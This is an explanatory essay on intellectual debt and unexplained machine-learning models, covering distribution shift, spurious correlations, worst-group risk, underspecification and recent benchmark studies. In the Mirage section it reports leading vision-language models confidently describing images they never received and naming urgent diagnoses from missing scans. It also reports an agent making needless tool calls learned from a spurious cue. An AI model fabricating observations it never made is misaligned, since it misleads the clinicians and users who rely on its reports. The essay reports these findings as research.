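# The hidden costs of deploying AI systems that nobody can explain: spurious correlations, adversarial inputs and changing targets

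## Answers without explanations: what intellectual debt is

Intellectual debt is what people take on when they use an answer before anyone knows why it works. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, set out the idea in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), an essay about machine learning. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing one. The term compares using a discovery before understanding it to spending money before earning it. Like taking out a loan, relying on an unexplained answer can be worthwhile, but it can also turn out worse than expected.

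Zittrain writes about the trouble that right answers from artificial intelligence can cause later, whereas most criticism of the technology concerns wrong answers, including biased or careless ones and ones that serve a bad purpose. In the New Yorker version of his essay, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he asks readers to worry as well about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right".

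People acted on patterns they couldn't explain long before there were computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693 Halley used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, to work out how many of the city's roughly 34,000 people were alive at each age. From this table he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and then calculate the fair price of an annuity, which pays its holder a fixed sum every year for life. The English crown was then selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Halley didn't need a theory of why people die when they do to make these calculations, and he didn't have one.

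### How a model learns from examples

Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, does on a large scale what Halley did by hand. A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay might have records of 10,000 past loans (the figures for this lender, here and below, are invented). Each record contains inputs, which are the borrower's income, existing debts, months in the present job and missed payments. It also contains a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to learn to predict, which here is "defaulted" or "repaid". Somebody has to decide what qualifies a borrower for each label. In a Federal Reserve dataset that Hardt and Recht describe, a person was labeled a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on any account or acquiring a new debt-collection account.

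The lender shuffles its records and sets 2,000 of them aside. On the other 8,000 it fits a rule. A very simple rule multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the results, and predicts default if the total comes out above zero. The perceptron, a method that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, finds the weights by correcting mistakes. It starts with every weight at zero and picks a past loan at random. If the rule gets that loan wrong, or gets it right by too thin a margin, the method changes the weights according to

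$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + y\,x,$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs for that loan and $y$ is $+1$ for a default and $-1$ for a repayment. The change pushes the total for that loan towards the correct side of zero. If the rule already gets the loan comfortably right, the weights stay as they are. Then the method picks another loan, and so on, many thousands of times.

The procedure relies on the fact that a short time in a job and default went together in these records, and it doesn't require a reason why they should. Modern neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of such sums and have far more weights, but they are also trained by making small corrections, one batch of examples after another. Training for large language models begins the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels, because the "outcome" for any stretch of text is the next word.

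A rule can do well on its training examples by fitting chance patterns in them, so the lender now tests it on the 2,000 loans it set aside. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets.

### What a test score guarantees

Say the rule gets 160 of the 2,000 held-out loans wrong, an error rate of 8%. That figure supports a precise claim about a precise population. Call the rule $f$, and call the training distribution $P$: the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the lender's records came. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the average error over the whole of $P$,

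$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

and the 8% is an estimate of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for the estimate to be a good one. Nobody may have used the test cases in building the model. The test cases must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. And there must be enough of them.

How many is enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) applies to held-out data. For $n$ test cases, the chance that the measured error $\hat R$ misses the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ obeys

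$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With $n = 2{,}000$ and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03, so the lender can be fairly sure that the rule's average error on loans like these lies between 5% and 11%. To narrow the margin to one percentage point, it would need about 18,400 test loans. The inequality holds for any rule $f$, whether it is three lines of arithmetic or a network with a trillion weights, and whether or not anyone understands it. This is why people can trust unexplained models at all, and it is a better reason than critics of machine learning sometimes admit.

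But the guarantee covers an average, which can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed. A rule that erred on every one of them, and on about 3.2% of everybody else, would also have an 8% error rate. If 8% of borrowers default, a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would have the same error rate and be useless to a lender. The error rate also treats every mistake as equally bad, while a default may cost the lender twenty times what it loses by turning away a good customer.

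Weather forecasting provides a real example of the same difficulty. In 2023 GraphCast, a neural network, became the first machine-learning model to beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several of the main measures in WeatherBench, a public test of weather models. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether that made it ready for high-stakes use, such as planning an energy market, and conclude that the scores alone could not settle the question. Forecasts from GraphCast and similar models tend to blur at longer ranges, because smoothing reduces the risk of large errors, and the standard measures often penalise a model too lightly for missing a storm. They argue that a score supports a decision to deploy only if the measure behind it reflects how much mistakes would harm the people who rely on the forecast.

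The most fragile condition is that test cases come from the same distribution. Nobody can check it directly, and even small departures from it reduce accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how, in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Well-known models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking hardly changed. Recht's group suspected subtle differences in how the two sets were collected. If accuracy drops that much after a careful attempt to draw from the same population, a lender that opens a branch in another city should not expect its 8% to hold there.

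### Zittrain's argument

In *Intellectual Debt*, a book chapter that repeats the essay's argument, Zittrain (2022) compares machine learning to the drug industry. Drug companies have long found medicines by testing substances on mice and then on people, and a substance that passes its trials can be sold even if nobody knows how it works. According to the leaflet for modafinil, the mechanism by which it keeps people awake "is unknown". Aspirin dates from 1897, but according to Zittrain, nobody explained how it works until 1995.

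Aspirin is a more useful example because its explanation came in stages. Molecule of the Month's *Aspirin* (1996), a University of Bristol web page, credits the pharmacologist John Vane and his team with showing in 1971 that aspirin stops the body producing prostaglandins, substances that cause swelling and fever. The chemistry followed in 1995. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995), Michael Garavito's team found that the molecule splits in two and leaves one part stuck inside a tunnel in the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, where it blocks the raw material. The enzyme has two forms. One does routine work throughout the body, and blocking it upsets the stomach. The other appears during inflammation. None of the sixteen aspirin-type drugs then in use acted on only one form. Garavito recalled that four years earlier the industry had thought a better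 aspirin impossible. The explanation gave chemists a target, which a hundred years of successful use had not.

Zittrain compares intellectual debt to technical debt, the future maintenance work that people create by building or changing software in a hurry. His example is the Royal Bank of Scotland, where a routine software update went wrong in 2012 and cut millions of customers off from their money for days. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. Untangling old bank software is slow and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but somebody wrote every line for a reason, and a patient engineer can usually work out what it was. Nobody wrote the weights of a neural network, so there is no such reason to recover. Machine-learning systems also accumulate technical debt (engineers at Google published a well-known list of the maintenance problems), but a model with tidy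 code and full documentation can still carry all of its intellectual debt.

Zittrain gives three reasons to worry about intellectual debt. One is that nobody can say how an unexplained system will behave in unusual situations. He concedes that a model trained on a wide enough range of cases might never encounter an unusual one by accident, but an adversary can create one deliberately. Zittrain's examples are a photograph of a cat that Google's image classifier labeled as guacamole and a plastic turtle that it labeled as a rifle.

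He also worries about systems that use one another's outputs as inputs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable used book about fly genetics cost just over $1.7 million on Amazon, and the next cheapest $2.1 million. By watching the prices change, he worked out that one seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 rounds.

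The story is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because the sellers, as Zittrain says, surely used nothing so sophisticated. Each seller's rule was one line long and easy to understand, and the trouble came from the combination. The story does show how much easier simple rules make the diagnosis. Eisen found the cause with a few days' prices and some arithmetic, which would have been harder if two large neural networks had been bidding against each other. It also would not have been obvious whose problem it was. Technical debt usually belongs to whoever runs the software, but Zittrain points out that intellectual debt can build up between systems that nobody connected on purpose.

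The worry Zittrain calls most profound is about science. Companies hold much of the data needed for good predictions, and they may be content with predictions that work. If funders also come to reward answers, academics will have less reason to look for the theories behind them, and the people best able to reduce intellectual debt will add to it instead. This forecast about institutions is the hardest of his claims to test. He supports it mainly with the doubts of one researcher in protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape, about what scientists are for once a model has outdone them.

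Zittrain does not reject unexplained answers. He writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was a mystery. He proposes a "balance sheet", a public record of where society has come to depend on answers without theories, so that researchers know which answers to explain first. Models that recommend medical treatment should go near the top of the list, though one that invents pizza recipes can stay unexplained. To make the record possible, he suggests that once a dataset or an algorithm reaches a certain level of public use, its owner should have to deposit a copy where academics can study it, much as an inventor has to publish an invention to get a patent. Companies that regard their models as trade secrets would presumably resist. Some of his critics think thorough testing can achieve most of what he wants from theory. Zittrain returned to the subject in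 a lecture at Clare Hall, a Cambridge college, in January 2020.

### Three things that can be unknown

"Nobody knows why it works" is too vague to describe an intellectual debt. A person who says this about a model might mean that nobody knows how it computes its answer, why its inputs predict the outcome, or under what conditions they will stop predicting it. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and a lot of confusion about "black boxes" comes from treating them as the same problem.

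The lender could replace its model with a simple scorecard. An applicant would get two points for a missed payment in the past year, one for a change of address in the past year, and one for less than two years in the present job. Anyone with three or more points would be refused. A refused applicant could redo the computation by hand, but the card doesn't explain why a change of address should predict default. Some people may move because they have fallen behind on the rent, or young people may move more often and have smaller savings. The card would work equally well on past records in either case, so its success on those records doesn't show which explanation is true.

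The difference matters as soon as circumstances change. If rent arrears explain the pattern, the point for moving will be misleading in a year when a big employer relocates its staff, because many solvent people will be moving too. If youth explains it, the point will be misleading for anyone who moves at sixty. A lender that doesn't know why the point works can't predict when it will fail, even if the scorecard is easy to read.

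GraphCast is close to the reverse case. Nobody can usefully follow its computation, but meteorologists have a good physical theory of why today's pressure, temperature and wind affect next week's weather, and they can use it to get some idea of where the model might fail. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that climate change moves the weather away from the records on which such models train, and that studies have found that models cope better when they incorporate knowledge of the climate. But they know of no test of these models under drastically different atmospheric conditions.

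Philosophers writing about "opacity", the usual academic word, have mostly split the question of how a model computes into parts. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* cites Kathleen Creel's division into functional, structural and run opacity, which concern, roughly, the algorithm, the code that implements it, and a single run on a particular machine. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the finished rule from the training that produced it, and notes that researchers can have complete access to the training procedure without understanding it.

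*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Emily Sullivan's view that scientists' understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to be about, rather than by the model's complexity. This is very nearly the question of why the inputs predict the outcome. The scorecard supports her view, because it is perfectly clear and still doesn't provide that evidence. Looking inside a model can still help, because anyone who wants to know why a network's inputs predict default has to find out first which inputs it is using, whereas a scorecard lists them.

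People who know why something works may still not know when it will fail. The Bristol page notes that doctors now discourage giving aspirin to children because, during a viral illness, it can be fatal to those who develop a rare condition called Reye's syndrome. The account of prostaglandins does not indicate that danger.

### Two distributions

All of this fits a simple frame. A test measures error under the training distribution $P$. The costs arise under another distribution, $Q$, which describes the cases that the model meets once it is in use. If $c$ is what each kind of mistake costs in practice, the lender cares about

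$$C_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[c(f(X),Y)\big],$$

and what it has is an estimate of $R_P(f)$. Halley's table already had this gap in it. His $P$ was the population of Breslau, a small and stable city, and the annuities were on sale in England.

The gap can be large even when very little has changed. The earlier rule, which fails on every self-employed applicant and on 3.2% of the rest, has an error rate of 8% when the self-employed make up 5% of applicants. If their share rises to 20%, the error rate rises to about 22.5%, although the rule is the same and no kind of borrower behaves differently. When $\ell$ runs from 0 to 1, the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any one group of cases. Here that distance is 15 percentage points, and the error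 rate rose by 14.5. The increase was close to the limit because the rule fails on everyone in the group that grew and on few other applicants, which the lender could not have learned from the overall error rate of 8%.

$Q$ can come to differ from $P$ by chance, as when the lender expands into a city where people change address for other reasons. An attacker can also make it differ on purpose, and then average performance under $P$ offers almost no protection, because a model that fails on one case in a million will fail every time if an attacker sends it only that case. $Q$ can also change without anyone intending it, since jobs, prices and habits change while the model's weights stay fixed after training. The lender tends to discover these changes late because a loan may take a year or more to go bad. It can therefore be working under a new $Q$ for many months while every figure in its files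 still describes the old $P$.

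## How a model comes to rely on a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a statistical link that holds in the training data but does not come from the cause of the outcome, so it can vanish elsewhere. A model that bases its decisions on one has learned a shortcut. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a mole that they think is cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs that came to rely heavily on this surgical ink. The ink was a very good sign of cancer in the training photographs because a doctor had put it there after examining the patient. It would be missing if a clinic used the network to help make the diagnosis, because no doctor would have marked the mole yet.

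Shortcuts like this are common. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models relied on features such as textures and backgrounds in images, rare words in text and clinicians' habits in medical data.

### Why training rewards any predictive input

The lender with 8,000 training records could easily have the same problem. Suppose its files have a field for a second phone number. Staff who chase late payers ask for one, so there is usually a second number on file by the time a borrower defaults, and nobody remembers this when the records become training data. For simplicity, suppose half of the records are defaults. The phone field matches the label in 95% of records, meaning that there is a second number for a default and none for a repayment. The other input, whether the borrower's debts were too heavy for their income, is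 a real cause of default and matches the label in 85% of records. Given the label, the two inputs are independent, so defaulters with heavy debts are no more likely than other defaulters to have a second number.

Code each input $x_j$ as $+1$ if it points to default and $-1$ if it points to repayment. In a common form of training, the model outputs a probability $p$ of default, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true outcome. Each training step then changes the weight of input $j$ by

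$$\Delta w_j = \eta \cdot \text{average of } (t - p)\,x_j,$$

where $t$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight keeps growing as long as the input tends to point in the direction of the error that remains. The formula has no term for why it does. At the start every weight is zero and $p$ is one half for everybody, so the average works out at 0.45 for the phone field and 0.35 for the debts. The phone field's weight grows faster from the first step.

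Training settles when these averages reach zero. Because the inputs are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives the final weights:

$$w_{\text{phone}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad w_{\text{debts}} = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

When the two inputs agree, their weights add up to about 4.68, and the model gives its answer with 99% confidence. When they disagree, the phone field outweighs the debts by 1.21, and the model follows the phone field with 77% confidence. The debts therefore never change a decision, despite their substantial weight. Because the phone field determines every decision, the model is right in 95% of cases, both in training and on held-out records.

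This rule has the lowest average error possible with these two inputs. The inputs disagree in 18.5% of the records, and in those the phone field is right 77% of the time. A rule that used only the debts would score 85%, so a lender choosing between models by test score would reject it.

Suppose the model is then used on new applicants, whom nobody has chased for money, and half of them give a second number for ordinary reasons, whether or not they will repay. The phone field now matches the outcome only half of the time, and the model's accuracy falls to 50%. Predicting from the debts alone would still be 85% accurate. The model is also overconfident. It assigns its prediction a probability of 99% when the two inputs point to the same outcome, but is right 85% of the time, and 77% when they point to different outcomes, but is right only 15% of the time.

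The cue did this much damage only because it predicted the label better than the cause did. If the phone field had agreed with the label in 80% of records, its weight would have been about 1.39, the model would have followed the debts whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would have stayed at 85%. In a model with many inputs, though, even a weak cue can change the prediction in close cases.

### Average risk and worst-group risk

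The 95% test score hid the problem because it is an average. To bring the problem out, researchers sort the cases into groups by label and cue, which gives four groups here, and measure the error in each. If $R_g(f)$ is the average error of the rule $f$ in group $g$, and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the cases, then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \pi_g R_g(f), \qquad R_{\max} = \max_g R_g(f), \qquad \Delta = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}.$$

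The first quantity is the average risk and the second is the worst-group risk. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between them to measure how much a model relies on the cue. The framework comes from a 2019 paper by Shiori Sagawa and others. The lender's model accepts every defaulter without a second number and refuses every good customer who has one, so its worst-group risk is 100%. Its average risk is 5%, which makes the gap 95 points. The rule that uses only the debts has a risk of 15% in every group, so its gap is zero.

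Researchers have built or adapted test sets to measure reliance on spurious correlations. One popular task is to classify whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, so a model can learn to use gender as a cue for hair color. UrbanCars has two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. Each image combines a city or country car, a city or country background, and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups. Papers in this field, such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), now commonly use accuracy in the worst group, the one where the model is least accurate, as their main measure.

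But worst-group risk can be calculated only after someone identifies the cue, because the groups depend on it. The lender could not have calculated this risk until an employee became suspicious of the phone field, and the methods that search for unsuspected shortcuts have problems too. The measure is also based on the label, so it doesn't detect whether the label is itself a proxy, as when a parole model predicts rearrest instead of danger.

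### Simple cues and arbitrary choices

Models tend to rely on simple cues even when a harder feature would work just as well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with planted cues. When the cue was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, the models relied on it almost exclusively, and their accuracy fell steeply in the groups where the cue was misleading.

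The training formula suggests one reason. Suppose the lender's model learns the phone field first. Once that weight has reached 2.94, little error is left to correct, and the average push on the weight for debts has fallen from 0.35 to about 0.07. With only two inputs, the model still learns the weight for debts eventually. An image network can detect brightness in its first layers, but it needs many layers of well-adjusted weights to recognise a smile. If it learns brightness first, training may stop before the weak push that remains has adjusted those weights.

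In other cases the training data don't determine which feature the model relies on. Suppose a second phone number and heavy debts always occurred together in the lender's records. Only the sum of their weights would then matter, so a model that put all the weight on the phone field would get the same scores as one that put it all on the debts. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on details people rarely think about, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

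Epidemiology provides an example. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Many pairs of values fit these counts equally well, and their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

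To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On the usual test set, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These copies performed alike on the types of camera in their training data but differed noticeably on a type that was missing from it.

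Language models varied in which stereotypes they used. D'Amour and colleagues compared a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their associations of gender with jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The effect was not large in every model. Among copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain.

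An underspecified model calls for a different response from one like the lender's first model. If a cue predicts the label better than the cause does, every retrained copy will learn the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. If the data leave the choice between cue and cause open, the copies will disagree on unusual cases, which anyone can check by training several. One of those copies may be the model the lender wants, but the ordinary test score can't identify it.

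### The model that rated asthma as protective

In a famous medical example, the misleading link was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

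Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 11% of patients in general and that asthma would double this to 22%, but that intensive care then cuts it by two thirds. The records will show about 7% of asthmatics dying, against 11% of the others. A model that learns that asthmatics are at lower risk is right about patients who get the usual care, and tests on held-out patients from the same hospitals would confirm it. But a hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

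Whether the model is wrong depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for a health insurer but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

The neural network never determined any patient's care, though the story is often told as if it nearly sent asthmatics home. Nobody saw the asthma rule inside it either. The team inferred that it must have learned the rule because the rule-based system had learned it from the same records. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the network might have learned other patterns of the same kind, which they had no way to look for. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have been getting extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

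Their worry turned out to be reasonable. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a readable curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It found the asthma pattern again and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, Caruana says the old network had probably learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them.

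An editor who finds the pattern still needs the right weight to replace it. Setting the asthma weight to zero stops the model from rating asthmatics as lower risk, but the model then treats them as average patients. The correct weight is positive, but a doctor has to estimate its size because the records contain little information about it, since few of the asthmatics in them went without intensive care.

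### Answering questions about missing images

The models in these examples each had one narrow task. Today's general models can answer questions about almost any picture, and they can take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were then among the most capable: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions from six well-known benchmarks of image and video understanding, three of them medical or biological, once with the images and once without. The prompts were the same both times, and the models were not told that the images were missing. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. For individual benchmarks the figure ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

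These percentages exaggerate what the models could do without the images, because they include lucky guesses. Random guessing would get about half the answers right on one of the benchmarks, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and 20% on another, a medical benchmark with five options per question. On the medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 got 65.5% right with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy, but slightly more than half of its accuracy above chance. Some of this is legitimate, since a patient's history in the text can make one diagnosis more likely than another, but it is still a lot for a test meant to measure how well a model understands images.

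The same team then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it beat all the leading models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model never saw the X-rays, its score can't reflect skill at reading them. It must have picked up patterns in how people or programs had written the questions and answers. Asadi and colleagues say one possible source of these patterns is bias from the language models that help generate such questions.

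So the result is in large part a criticism of the benchmarks. The team propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without its image. When they did this to three benchmarks, only about a quarter of the questions were left. On the remaining questions in a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, worse than random guessing among five options. The procedure evidently also removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps ones that are hard for it. The team accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models included in the procedure.

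The models were also flawed. When asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, the leading models confidently described the images more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose patients from nonexistent scans and photographs, it often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. If an upload failed in a hospital, a doctor could receive a detailed report on an image the model never received. Asadi and colleagues show that a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a model used the image. They do not claim that models never use images, and they did not examine the models' internal workings.

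A small experiment shows how hard it is to measure how much a model relies on images. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o. Much of GPT-4o's drop came from refusing to answer when it saw a blank. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o made more use of the images than the other models did. The models might also have seen some of the exam questions during training, which the team did not check.

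A single word can also be a shortcut. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested whether a language model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers when only the word for the patient's gender changed. The model was asked whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, chosen because gender should not affect the answer. Its answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for high blood pressure. Much larger models may do better.

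### Agents that search for no reason

An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, may learn a shortcut that hardly shows in its final answers. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. They tagged every factual question with what looked like a reference to a web index. Then they gave the agent new maths problems, with and without the tag.

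On one set of school maths problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the extra searches. On harder maths, the tag raised the search rate by 19.9 percentage points.

The reverse experiment had almost no effect. When the maths problems carried a tag suggesting programming during training, the agent did not start running needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because it never got better at the maths. Its accuracy there stayed at around 45 to 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. On this view, an agent can link a cue only to a skill it has acquired, so more capable agents may pick up more such shortcuts. The meaning of the tag mattered too. When the factual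 questions carried a tag suggesting programming, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points. So although the tag in the main experiment was irrelevant to the maths, the model probably already associated its wording with searching.

The correlation also had to be strong. When the cue was instead an instruction about how to format the answer, needless searching on the harder maths rose by 21.7 points if the cue always came with factual questions and by 11.7 points if it did so 80% of the time. At 70%, the effect disappeared. All these results come from one small model, with 1,000 training examples and a single random seed for each run, and D'Amour's results are a reason not to rely heavily on a single seed. The link with skill rests on only two kinds of task, which differ in many other ways.

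Agents that keep a memory can carry a shortcut from one task to the next. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on four sets of tasks, and added cases in which two things had often occurred together without one causing the other. In simulated household tasks, one memory system raised a model's accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the agent acted on one kind of misleading pattern from 10.6% to 39.5%. The system retrieved both useful and misleading memories by how closely they matched the task, then stored the agent's resulting actions as new evidence.

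### Repairs and what they require

The most direct fix is to change how much each group counts in training. The phone field agrees with the label in 7,600 of the lender's 8,000 records. If each of the other 400 counts 19 times as much, the field agrees with the label in exactly half of the weighted data. The model's weight on the field becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the model has to rely on the debts. Accuracy on old records drops from 95% to 85%, and a manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model got worse. The 400 records now carry half of the total weight, so mistakes in them matter much more than before.

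Group DRO, from Sagawa's 2019 paper, pursues the same aim by minimising the worst-group risk instead of the average. During training it keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest error. To use either method, developers must know the cue and its value in every training record, and they need at least some records in which it misleads. A method called "just train twice" avoids most of the labelling. It trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the records the first one got wrong. The lender's first model is wrong in exactly the 400 records where the phone field misleads, so its mistakes would identify the right records. This works only if the first model has learned the shortcut and most of its mistakes come from that.

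Retraining only the last layer takes less work. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn the input into features, and the last layer combines these in a weighted sum. Ordinary training may produce a good feature for the real cause but give it too little weight, as happened with the lender's debts. Engineers can then leave the earlier layers unchanged and refit the last one on a small set of cases in which the cue does not predict the label. They still have to know the cue to assemble that set, and the method does not work if a simple cue stopped the network from ever developing the better feature.

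Yang and colleagues based their agent's reward on its decisions to use a tool as well as on its answers. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each unnecessary call. Needless searching on maths problems fell to almost zero, and accuracy stayed about the same. This repair doesn't require knowing about the tag, but someone has to define what counts as a necessary search and trust another model to recognise one. The results for this repair come from maths problems, where the right number of searches is zero, so an agent that had simply become reluctant to search would have looked just as good.

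Other methods try to work without knowing the particular cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two vision-language models extra training on many kinds of shortcut. The models got better at resisting kinds they had not seen, but worse at ordinary questions. Sakib and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. They track how its preference between two answers develops from layer to layer, and use that pattern to decide whether to strengthen the preference, oppose it or leave it. This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. For high blood pressure, swapping the gender word still changed 38.0% of answers, down from 53.5%.

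Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", the paper that introduced UrbanCars, reports this effect. If the lender's files had a second leaked field as reliable as the phone field, deleting the phone field would leave the model just as accurate on old records and still useless on new applicants.

### Whether scale has helped

Larger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes on average, but they don't necessarily rely less on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. The rank correlation between parameter count and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet. It was 0.48 for the worst group in CelebA, where there is one spurious cue, and only 0.05 for the worst group in UrbanCars, where there are two.

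The larger models in such a collection often have better training data as well, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The bigger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, accuracy in the worst group rose in 12 and fell in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. This is better evidence that size has no dependable effect than that it does harm. Results were erratic even within one family, where three models of increasing size scored 79.3%, 82.3% and 84.5% on ImageNet but 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4% in the worst group of UrbanCars. Size was more strongly associated with accuracy on pictures where both cues pointed to the right answer than on those where both were misleading. Part of the reason may be that bigger models are better at using context, which makes them less accurate when the context is misleading.

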